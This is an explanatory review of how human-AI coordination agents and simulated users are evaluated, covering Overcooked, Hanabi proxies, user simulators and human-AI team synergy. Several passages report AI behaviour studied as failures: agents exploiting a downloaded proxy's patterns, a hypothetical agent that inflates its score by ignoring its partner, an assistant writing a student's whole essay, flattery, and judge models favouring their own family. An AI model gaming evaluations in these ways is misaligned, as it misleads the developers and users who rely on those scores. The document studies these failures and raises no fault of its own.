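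Hu and colleagues came to regard high cross-play as necessary for playing well with people. That is a sensible rule for choosing a training method without human data, but it can't be true of every individual agent. If people always pulled the leftmost lever, a self-play agent that happened to have settled on that lever would score 1.0 with them, although its method's cross-play score was 0.11. A low score is a reason to doubt the method, but a particular agent trained with it could still play well with people by chance.

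### Training with and without a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues had taken a more direct approach in 2019, by giving the agent data about people. They recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked online and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long. From half of these games they trained a network to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation of a person as its partner. (Such models can also serve as test partners, which raises separate problems.)

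They compared it with two kinds of agent trained without any human play. One kind learned through ordinary self-play and the other through population-based training, in which a group of agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

With the 60 human participants, the agent trained on human data scored higher than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all five kitchens was statistically significant over both (p = 0.01 and p < 0.01, respectively). In some kitchens it also did better with a person than two people did together. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

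Carroll and colleagues describe some of those habits. The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one. They would wait for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained on human data stuck to the shorter route when fetching soup with a plate, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

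This could be evidence that agents need to learn about people, but Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. The imitation model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent may have practised in a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training was also supposed to add variety and hadn't helped. But they conceded that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

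Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gave this explanation much more support. The method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train several self-play agents from different seeds, and save copies of each at different points in its training.
2. Freeze all these copies, and train a new agent to score well with every one of them.

The different seeds produce partners with different conventions. The early copies are slow and make mistakes, so the new agent also has to cope with weak partners. In the kitchen game, fictitious co-play agents scored significantly higher than agents from self-play, population-based training and training with a human model, both with unfamiliar agents and with people. The people also strongly preferred the fictitious co-play agents.

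So training with the right kind of variety among simulated partners was enough to beat an agent trained on a simple model of people, without any human data. But partners that differ in skill and convention can still all have the same goal. The agent that spoiled a person's tomato soup by adding onions was trained with fictitious co-play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* recommends adding training partners with other preferences, including preferences that lower the score.

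### Human tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly vary the training partners in better ways or infer what sort of partner the agent has. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorts partners into types and updates its estimate of its partner's type during the game. Kang and colleagues' state blocking penalises training partners for approaching certain situations, such as a cook standing in a particular corridor, so that they learn detours.

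Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP, an agent for kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares. PIP estimates where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next.

| Study | People | Kitchens | Length of each game | Measures besides the joint score |
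|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) | 119 | One of three per person | 4 minutes | Trust, fluency, workload, coordination, satisfaction |
| Kang and colleagues (May 2026) | 40 | Five standard Overcooked kitchens | 60 seconds | Collisions per delivery, fluency |
| Yang and colleagues (October 2026) | 66 | Burrito kitchen with a restricted view | 120 seconds | Ranking of agents, six groups of ratings |
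| Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) | 73 | Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit | 200 timesteps | Ratings such as adaptability and frustration |

All four studies had each person play with several agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher with people than either rival did. People also rated it higher for trust and fluency than the simpler rival, which was trained directly on a population of partners. Kang and colleagues' agent had the highest joint score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest fluency ratings.

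Yang and colleagues' participants first completed a 19-step tutorial with a minute of free practice. They then played with PIP and two rivals, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both rivals learn from partners produced by a generative model, and GOAT's training also searches for partners that are difficult for it. Teams with PIP scored 476.0 on average, compared with 370.4 for GOAT and 355.7 for GAMMA. Afterwards, 48 of the 66 participants ranked PIP first, far more than the 22 or so expected if people had no preference. Another 10 chose GAMMA and 8 chose GOAT. However, participants compared only three agents after two minutes with each, and they may have liked PIP partly because they had scored more points with it.

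Zhang and colleagues trained their agent in thousands of randomly generated kitchens that excluded the two used in the human test. Four of the five rivals had trained in those two kitchens, which made the test easier for them. The 73 participants played once with each of the six methods, in random order. For every game the software drew one of eight trained agents, so that one lucky training run couldn't decide the result. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score, and participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way.

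These experiments are better than a comparison of self-play scores, and some of the differences are large. However, in all four studies the winning agent was the researchers' own. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the others, and a method that didn't win would be harder to publish. A test of all four agents by a group that built none of them would be much stronger evidence about which is best.

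The speed of the agents matters too. The TALENTS kitchen ran at ten steps a second, but people managed only three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed the agents to match. An agent that acts at every step makes about three moves for each of its partner's, and could finish much of the work before the partner could join in.

### An agent that does all the work

Suppose an agent, Z, ignores its partner except to walk around them. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it delivers five soups by itself in 400 timesteps, for 100 points. This score is hypothetical but modest, since the best pairs in Kang and colleagues' tests averaged 246. If Z were added to their seven methods, it would have the third-highest cross-play score in that kitchen even if its partners contributed nothing, behind state blocking (168) and fictitious co-play (107).

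Z meets the usual standard for zero-shot coordination because it scores well with strangers without prior agreement. It may even be the safest choice if only soup deliveries matter, because it ignores its partner and so can't misunderstand them. But its score doesn't show that Z can share a job. Collisions per delivery wouldn't reveal that Z ignores its partner either, since Z makes many deliveries and steps around people.

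Some studies, such as *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, include a reference score for a person playing alone. Beating that score doesn't show that the person paired with Z contributed, because a fast agent can easily outscore a lone person. Carroll and colleagues' rough figure for one person in Counter Circuit works out to 60 points per 400 timesteps. A better check is to pair Z with a partner that stands still out of the way. If Z scores as much with that partner as with a person, the person's work added nothing to the total.

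Another check is to use a task that nobody can complete alone, such as Forced Coordination, where Z would score 0. In Yang and colleagues' open kitchen, PIP scored 249.0 with unfamiliar simulated partners and the best rival scored 165.5. In their version of Forced Coordination, PIP scored 25.4 and the best rival 24.0, a difference smaller than the standard errors. TALENTS also lost its lead in a forced kitchen, where the simpler agent trained directly on the population did better.

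This doesn't prove that either agent does all the work elsewhere. TALENTS suggests that its agent learned less in the forced kitchen because many of its training partners were too incompetent for the pair to earn any reward. State blocking, however, had the highest cross-play score in Forced Coordination too, with 160 compared with 140 for fictitious co-play. Still, a large advantage in an open kitchen may not carry over to a job that has to be shared.

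An agent can also leave most of the hard work to its partner, as Carroll and colleagues' agent trained on human data did with a simulated human in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. To tell that agent from Z, researchers would have to record who fetched the onions, filled the pots and delivered the soup.

Questionnaires give some indirect evidence about the division of labour. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each agent's role complemented their own. All three agents scored lower on this than on any of the other five groups of ratings. Even PIP, which received 5.27 for overall teamwork, received only 4.35 on this measure.

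## Simulated people as test partners

Yang and colleagues needed 66 people to compare three agents. A developer who changes an agent every day can't repeat a study like that after each change, so many researchers test first with a human proxy, a program built to imitate human play. The proxy takes the person's place and can play thousands of games overnight. These games measure V(P, A), the score with the proxy P. It is an open question how close this comes to V(H, A), the score with a real person.

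### Building a proxy from human games

Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies for Hanabi, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. They first collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players combine strategies from a shared written collection called the H-group conventions. They kept some games out of training to test the proxies on new human games.

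The researchers next trained a network by behaviour cloning, the method Carroll and colleagues had used in the kitchen game. In Hanabi, the network receives everything one player has observed and done so far in a game, and outputs a probability for each possible move. Training raises the probability of the move the person actually made. The researchers also shuffled the colours of the cards during training, so that whatever the network learned about red cards would apply to blue ones too.

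A cloned player's errors compound. It has learned only from positions that people reached, so one odd move can lead to a position that hardly occurs in the data, where its next prediction is worse. If a clone made one move in every 100 turns that no person would make, almost half of its two-player games, which last about 65 turns, would contain at least one such move. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. None of the human games in the data had a score of zero, which is the score for losing all three lives.

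To correct this, Dizdarević and colleagues trained each clone further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The quantity that training minimises is

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ × D(clone, proxy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's move probabilities differ from the original clone's. It is zero if they are identical. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. With λ set to zero, the agents quickly lost the ability to play well even with their own copies, and they coordinated poorly with the proxies. With the penalty, the finished proxies lost all three lives in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play, close to the human average of 23.09.

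Three checks compared the proxies with human play:

- On unseen two-player games, the person's actual move was the proxy's first choice 63% of the time and among its top four 95% of the time. In three-player games, the first choice was right 43% or 44% of the time.
- The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about each card when they played it.
- The proxies usually coordinated well with the original clones, although some of these games failed completely.

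The third check is weak evidence, because each proxy started as one of those clones. The first check is much stronger, but it tests one move at a time, in positions that people reached with other people. An unfamiliar agent will create positions that these players rarely produce, and a test partner is most useful if it responds to those positions as a person would. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies still need to play with real people.

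### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The proxies are the test partners in a public competition, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Entrants may train on 3,079 released human games, including 1,221 with three players. The organisers keep the rest of the data private, partly to encourage methods that need few human games.

They also keep the proxies on their own server. If entrants could download a proxy, they could train an agent against it for millions of games, and the agent would learn to exploit that proxy's patterns of play. Instead, entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. An optional second part scores how well an agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

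The organisers tested several known methods. Off-belief learning trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, and uses no human data. "Trained with a clone" is the approach Carroll and colleagues used in the kitchen game. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting.

| Agent playing with the proxies | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
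|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Trained with a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
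| Behaviour cloning alone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Off-belief learning did best with two players, so the released games gave the other methods no advantage over it. More data would have helped, since an agent trained with a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.59 instead of 19.41. Fictitious co-play beat agents trained with a human model in the kitchen game but did worse than such agents here with two players, though the researchers trained only one fictitious co-play agent.

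The cloned agent did best of the agents that the organisers tested on predicting human moves, yet it had the lowest average score of all nine agents when playing with the proxies. Predicting a typical move and surviving a whole game are different skills, so prediction accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a proxy.

These scores also depend on whose play the proxies imitate. A written description of the H-group conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91. A beginner who has never read those conventions might play better with a different agent.

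### Language models in the role of the user

Behaviour cloning needs thousands of recorded games. To simulate users in conversations, researchers increasingly give a language model a goal and a description of a person to play.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated people in place of human participants. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human answers in some cases, then rely on the simulation in related cases without human data. In statistical calibration, they collect human and simulated answers for the same cases, measure the simulation's error and correct for it.

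Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation is suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. Replacing people entirely with a model requires meeting two conditions. First, the model must not have been trained on the situations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about; otherwise it may reproduce a published result from memory. Second, its errors must not change the quantity being estimated. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. If simulated users rate agent X one point too high and agent Y one point too low, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the agents is off by two points.

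The second condition is almost impossible to establish without the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

Calibration avoids the need for an accurate simulation. One version estimates a human average as

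human mean − λ × (simulated mean for the same people − simulated mean for a larger sample),

where λ now sets how much weight the simulation gets. For example, suppose 50 people average 18 points with an agent, simulations of those 50 average 20, and simulations of 5,000 similar people average 21. With λ = 1, the estimate is 18 − (20 − 21) = 19. In other words, the simulation was two points too high where the researchers could check it, so they subtract two from 21.

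Adding simulated decisions to human ones has so far brought only a small benefit. In one study of moral dilemmas, combining 100,000 simulated decisions with 10,000 human ones gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given. Calibration also requires data from people who have used the agent being tested, so simulated people can make a human test of a new agent somewhat smaller but can't replace it.

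### Cost, repeatability and speed

Proxies are cheap. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, and their simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. The low cost also makes it possible to run more games, which reduces random error. Dizdarević and colleagues' self-play averages have standard errors of only 0.03 points because each comes from 5,000 games. But extra games don't remove bias. If people would score two points less than the proxy, the average would still be about two points too high after another 5,000 games.

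Repeatability is an advantage of simulated people if every laboratory uses the same fixed program, but it is harder to achieve with commercial language models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept one customer-service agent fixed and changed the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also considered Sonnet 3.5, but its developer had already retired it.

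Fast iteration is the most attractive benefit for developers and also the riskiest. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores best with a proxy is selecting partly for skill with people and partly for a fit to that proxy's peculiarities. The Hanabi organisers prevent this by allowing one run per key, which also rules out using their proxies for daily testing. A sensible compromise is to develop with one proxy, check with another built from different data, and then test with people. Developers of agents for the mobile game *Honor of Kings* likewise used a model of human play before they brought in human players.

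### Checking a proxy against people

A proxy meant for comparing agents should rank them in the same order as people do, and the differences between agents should be the same size. Take four agents with these invented scores:

| Agent | Score with the proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 |
| B | 18 | 16 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 12 |

The proxy orders five of the six pairs of agents correctly. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, and random ranking would give about 0. The proxy correctly picks A as the best agent, but it doubles A's lead over B and ranks C above D, even though people do better with D. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes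 a similar standard that combines τ with agreement on the gaps between scores.

No one has yet published this check for the Hanabi proxies. It would require people to play with several of the agents in the challenge's table. In the kitchen game, Carroll and colleagues' agent had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation, which suggests that the size of an agent's advantage is harder to predict from simulation than how agents rank.

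Most direct checks involve conversation. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents and rate them. They compared those ratings with ratings of simulated conversations using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents with simple simulated users, and 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulated user was given a profile of a real person's knowledge and writing style.

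These correlations are encouraging, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to match. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations. The correlations also cover 27 combinations of assistant and task type, so they don't only reflect how the nine assistants rank.

*EIBench (2026)*, a test of how language models handle users' emotions, compared two rankings from simulated users with one from people. The simulated rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with the human one, but both placed people's top two models in the middle. Each simulator also favoured its own model. Developers could probably have used either simulated ranking to discard weak models, but they would have missed people's favourites if they had used it to choose the best.

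People aren't perfectly consistent, which limits how well any simulation can match them. *PRISM-X (2026)* compared simulated and human preferences in 1,855 trials and found that people's own ratings and rankings of the same models had an average correlation (τ) of only 0.57. The simulations still recovered people's broad preferences between models.

The evidence on the size of effects is less favorable to simulated people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings according to company rules. The same agent also served 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

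Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give details such as order numbers at once, and they rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. The researchers used only one agent for the main comparison with people, so the study can't show whether simulated customers would rank agents correctly. They recommend testing many agents in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

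Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate with simulated users was lower than with real people on some tasks and higher on others. They sorted 18 tasks by the agent's success rate over five simulated runs. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 31% of conversations on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and in 39% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the first difference is probably chance, because an agent can fail a task five times through bad luck and then do better with anyone. The average over all six difficulty levels was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with people, so comparing only the averages would have hidden most of the errors.

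The simulation's average error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). Researchers who have checked a simulation with one group therefore still need to check it with others.

Realism is easier to measure than reliability, but a realistic proxy is not necessarily a reliable one. *SimEval-IR (2026)* tested this with simulated users of search systems. The best of seven realism measures had an absolute correlation of only 0.43 with how well the simulated users ranked the systems. The correct ranking came from judgements of which documents were relevant, so the result doesn't show agreement with live users.

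### Rating behaviour that may affect people

Some researchers use simulated people to study how an assistant might affect its users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of behaviour. Of these, 460 describe something an assistant should do, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as excessive flattery.

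For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns and put pressure on the assistant at planned moments. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mentions that enrolment closes soon. The assistant passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each conversation and decided whether the measured behaviour had occurred.

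Over 48,540 conversations, ten assistants showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 53.1% of the time. For learning and skill development, the rates were much lower, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay.

ImpactBench had no real students to test before and after using an assistant, so it did not measure learning. A student who handed in that essay would probably have learned less than one who wrote it, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they measured behaviour expected to affect people, not human outcomes. They also designed the conversations to provoke failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

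GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings matched the majority view of outside human experts in 83.3% of the cases where several experts had judged the same conversation. This is evidence that Luna can recognise the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has the expected effect. Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were also among the ten assistants under test, and Luna came second on both kinds of measure. Luna may have ranked that high because it behaved well, but a judge from outside the group would have removed doubt about this.

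Researchers could test whether these ratings predict human outcomes by randomly assigning students to assistants that scored high or low on supporting learning, then later testing the students without any assistant. If the students with high-scoring assistants did better, the ratings would help predict at least one effect on people.

### Changes that a fixed proxy can't show

The Hanabi proxies respond to their partner's earlier moves in the game. If an agent gives a strange hint, the proxy's later moves can depend on it. But the network never changes and starts every game the same way, so any carry-over effect is zero, whatever the agent does. In the earlier example of agents X and Y, the invented person delivered three soups alone after playing with X and five after Y, while a fixed proxy would deliver the same number after playing with either.

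Over several games, people learn to work around an AI partner's habits, which raises the joint score. They may also decide that a fast agent doesn't need them and stop trying, or lose trust after a bad mistake and start ignoring good hints. A simulated person with fixed behavior does none of this, so even if its joint score with the agent is accurate for a person's first game, it could be too low or too high for the tenth.

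Researchers could build a proxy that changes over time. To train it, they would need records of how people's play and trust changed over many sessions with different agents. Those records could be useful for later agents, but collecting them means running the long human experiment first.

Even without such records, a researcher can simulate a drop in trust by instructing a language model to act like someone whose agent has let them down. The result would be a prediction about people, and current models seem to rate agents too leniently to predict this well. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and the human participants rate the same conversations, GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again.

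## Team results compared with the person alone and the agent alone

When real people work with an agent, their joint score is hard to interpret without knowing how each would have scored alone. Suppose a person and an agent work through 100 questions and get 85 right. If the person would have got 60 alone, the agent helped a lot. But if the agent would have got 90 alone, adding the person lowered the score.

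### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, keep these two comparisons apart. If V(H) is the person's score alone, V(A) the agent's score alone and V(H, A) the joint score, then

augmentation = V(H, A) − V(H),

synergy = V(H, A) − the larger of V(H) and V(A).

In the example, augmentation is 85 − 60 = 25 and synergy is 85 − 90 = −5.

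Synergy can't be higher than augmentation, and the two are equal whenever the person alone does at least as well as the agent alone. Augmentation can be large even if the person contributes nothing. For example, if someone who scores 60 alone copies every answer from an agent that scores 90, augmentation is 30 and synergy is 0.

Augmentation is the useful measure when a person has to take part, for legal or safety reasons or because they want to play. Synergy matters when someone can choose among the person, the agent and the team.

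In games it isn't always clear what "alone" means. The invented agent X delivered ten soups with a person in Cramped Room, where one person alone delivers a little under four. That gives an augmentation of about six soups, but almost any second cook would have added some soups, so two people playing together are a fairer baseline. Synergy depends on how many copies of X count as "the agent alone". It is −3 if the baseline is two copies, which deliver 13 soups together, but it would be +3 if the baseline were one copy that delivered seven by itself.

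Hanabi can't be played alone, and neither a person nor an agent can deliver soup alone in Forced Coordination. Measuring augmentation and synergy in such tasks therefore requires substitute baselines, such as a team of two people and a team of two copies of the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis doesn't include tasks like these.

### Synergy with stronger agents

Synergy gets harder to achieve as agents improve. Suppose the agent answers first and the person reviews its answers. The person corrects 40% of its mistakes but also replaces 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. With an agent that scores 90, the team keeps 81 right answers and gains 4 corrections, for a joint score of 85. The same person gets these results with other agents:

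| Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 70 | +10 | +10 |
| 70 | 60 | 75 | +15 | +5 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | +20 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 85 | +25 | −5 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | +30 | −10 |

The joint score rises by only five points for every ten the agent gains, so augmentation increases while synergy decreases. A better agent leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the agent scores 99 and the person still catches 40% of its mistakes, the team outscores the agent alone only if the person spoils fewer than about one right answer in 250. The fixed percentages are a simplification, because real people would probably overrule a strong agent less often but might also check it less carefully.

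A team that can only choose between the person's answer and the agent's can beat the agent alone by at most the share of questions that the person gets right and the agent gets wrong. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used 1,886 test items, this share was 8.9%. The AI system alone scored 68.9%, so choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored about 78%. The basic method of combining them scored 69.3%, partly because confidence was a poor guide to whose answer to use.

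### Results from pooled experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g to compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores in the opening example had a standard deviation of 20, the augmentation of 25 would be a g of about 1.25 and the synergy of −5 would be about −0.25.

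On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (augmentation of 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (synergy of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The averages combine very different results. Synergy was +0.46 where people were better than the AI system and −0.54 where the AI system was better. It was also negative (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but with only 34 results this was not clearly different from zero.

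One of the pooled studies used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for three different tasks. These are its results for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

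Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. This would explain the results in the table, but nobody tested it directly, and spotting fake reviews and identifying birds differ in many other ways.

Some of the negative synergy may be a statistical artefact, because the baseline is the higher of two noisy averages. If a person and an agent both have a true score of 70, the higher of their measured scores will usually be above 70, so a team that also has a true score of 70 will seem to do worse than its baseline. This bias is largest when the person and the agent are evenly matched, so it is unlikely to explain the whole loss where the AI system was clearly better.

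In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The pooled averages are therefore weak evidence about games like Overcooked, where both partners act.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) updated their earlier analysis, using AI agents to find, read and pool new experiments. The update covers only generative AI, such as language models, and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35, so the pattern held for newer systems.

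Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI system's performance alone, so most researchers still don't collect the data needed to calculate synergy. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Removing the outliers moves the synergy figure closer to zero, to −0.20.

Teams did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with higher augmentation, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. A trial that randomly assigned people to divided or undivided work would provide better evidence.

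### Accuracy and usefulness as a partner

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows why an employer choosing between two AI advisers can be mistaken to pick the more accurate one.

In their model, the adviser gives an answer and a confidence level, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the problem without it. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem costs an extra λ in time and effort, and gives the right answer with probability a. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the advice when the adviser's confidence is at least

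a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose the person is always right (a = 1), a mistake costs 1 and solving costs 0.5. The threshold is 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. Now take two invented advisers, Q and R, and 100 decisions:

- Q is certain and correct in 60 cases. In the other 40 it is 70% confident and gets 28 right. Its accuracy is 88%.
- R is certain and correct in 70 cases. In the other 30 it is only guessing, at 50% confidence, and gets 15 right. Its accuracy is 85%.

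With Q, the person accepts 60 answers and solves 40 problems, earning 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80. With R, the person accepts 70 and solves 30, earning 70 + 30 × 0.5 = 85. R is less accurate but a better partner, because Q's 28 correct answers in the uncertain cases add nothing when the person solves those problems anyway. If the advisers decided everything alone, Q would do better, earning 88 − 12 = 76 compared with 85 − 15 = 70 for R.

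Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of their own accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. Expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the payoff from actual outcomes rose in only three, all with artificial data, and fell in every comparison with real data.

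For credit risk and reoffending, the team's payoff with the retrained classifiers was 0.5 per decision, the same as the person would get by solving every problem alone. The classifiers' confidence had apparently fallen so low that the person would ignore them. The experiments also used a simulated user who was rational and perfectly accurate. So the argument that the most accurate agent need not be the best partner is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that developers can fix this by training agents differently.

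### The argument for testing teams

In chess, a "centaur" is a person and a computer playing as a team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that AI researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems do a task together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case with more emphasis on its social consequences. Put together, the argument goes like this:

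1. Benchmarks influence what AI developers build.
2. Most benchmarks test AI systems alone, often against a human score, so they reward systems that can replace people.
3. Replacing people tends to cost jobs, lower wages and increase inequality, while technology that complements people tends to make them more productive and create new work.
4. Solo tests also miss abilities that matter in a partner, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the other person learn.
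5. Researchers should therefore test teams as well.

The first premise is plausible, but developers also respond to customers. A company that wants to cut staff will buy software that lets it do so, whatever the leaderboards reward. The second premise fairly describes tests like ARC-AGI-3, in which human testers only provide a reference score.

The third premise is harder to connect to the conclusion. A tool can work very well with people and still eliminate jobs. If it doubles what each employee can produce and customers don't want more of the product, the employer needs half as many employees. A leaderboard of joint scores might also keep rewarding systems that could work alone. In the table of reviewed answers, the agent that scores 100 alone has the highest joint score and the highest augmentation, even though the person only makes its results worse. A leaderboard based on synergy would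 fit the argument better.

Evidence from games supports the fourth premise well. In Overcooked, self-play agents performed very well with each other but worse with people. However, Kulveit and colleagues misdescribe some of their evidence. They cite Bansal and colleagues as showing that more accurate AI can hurt a team because people struggle to predict complex models. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the person uses the AI's confidence levels perfectly, and the team does worse because the AI's added accuracy comes in cases where the person doesn't need it.

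Kulveit and colleagues also refer to "creative breakthroughs" by people and AI in Hanabi, and cite a 2021 study led by Siu. That study compared a rule-based agent with a learned one as partners for people. Scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred the rule-based agent, so the study is not evidence of creative breakthroughs. It does support another claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that researchers can test teams of people and AI in games.

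The conclusion can hold without the third premise. If people are going to use an agent, testing it with people gives more direct evidence of how well that will go, whatever the effect on wages.

### What a team test should record

*AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page for Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project, says that every centaur evaluation needs to specify who the human participants are, what interface they share with the AI system, and how the team's work is scored, including any limits on time and computing.

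The project summarises a model's results as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing, L is minutes of human time and Y is the team's performance. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI system alone f(K, 0) and the team f(K, L). Unlike a joint score alone, this function shows how much human time the team used to reach its result. If ten more minutes of human work raise a score from 85 to 88, each extra minute adds an average of 0.3 points, and a manager can decide whether that gain justifies the time.

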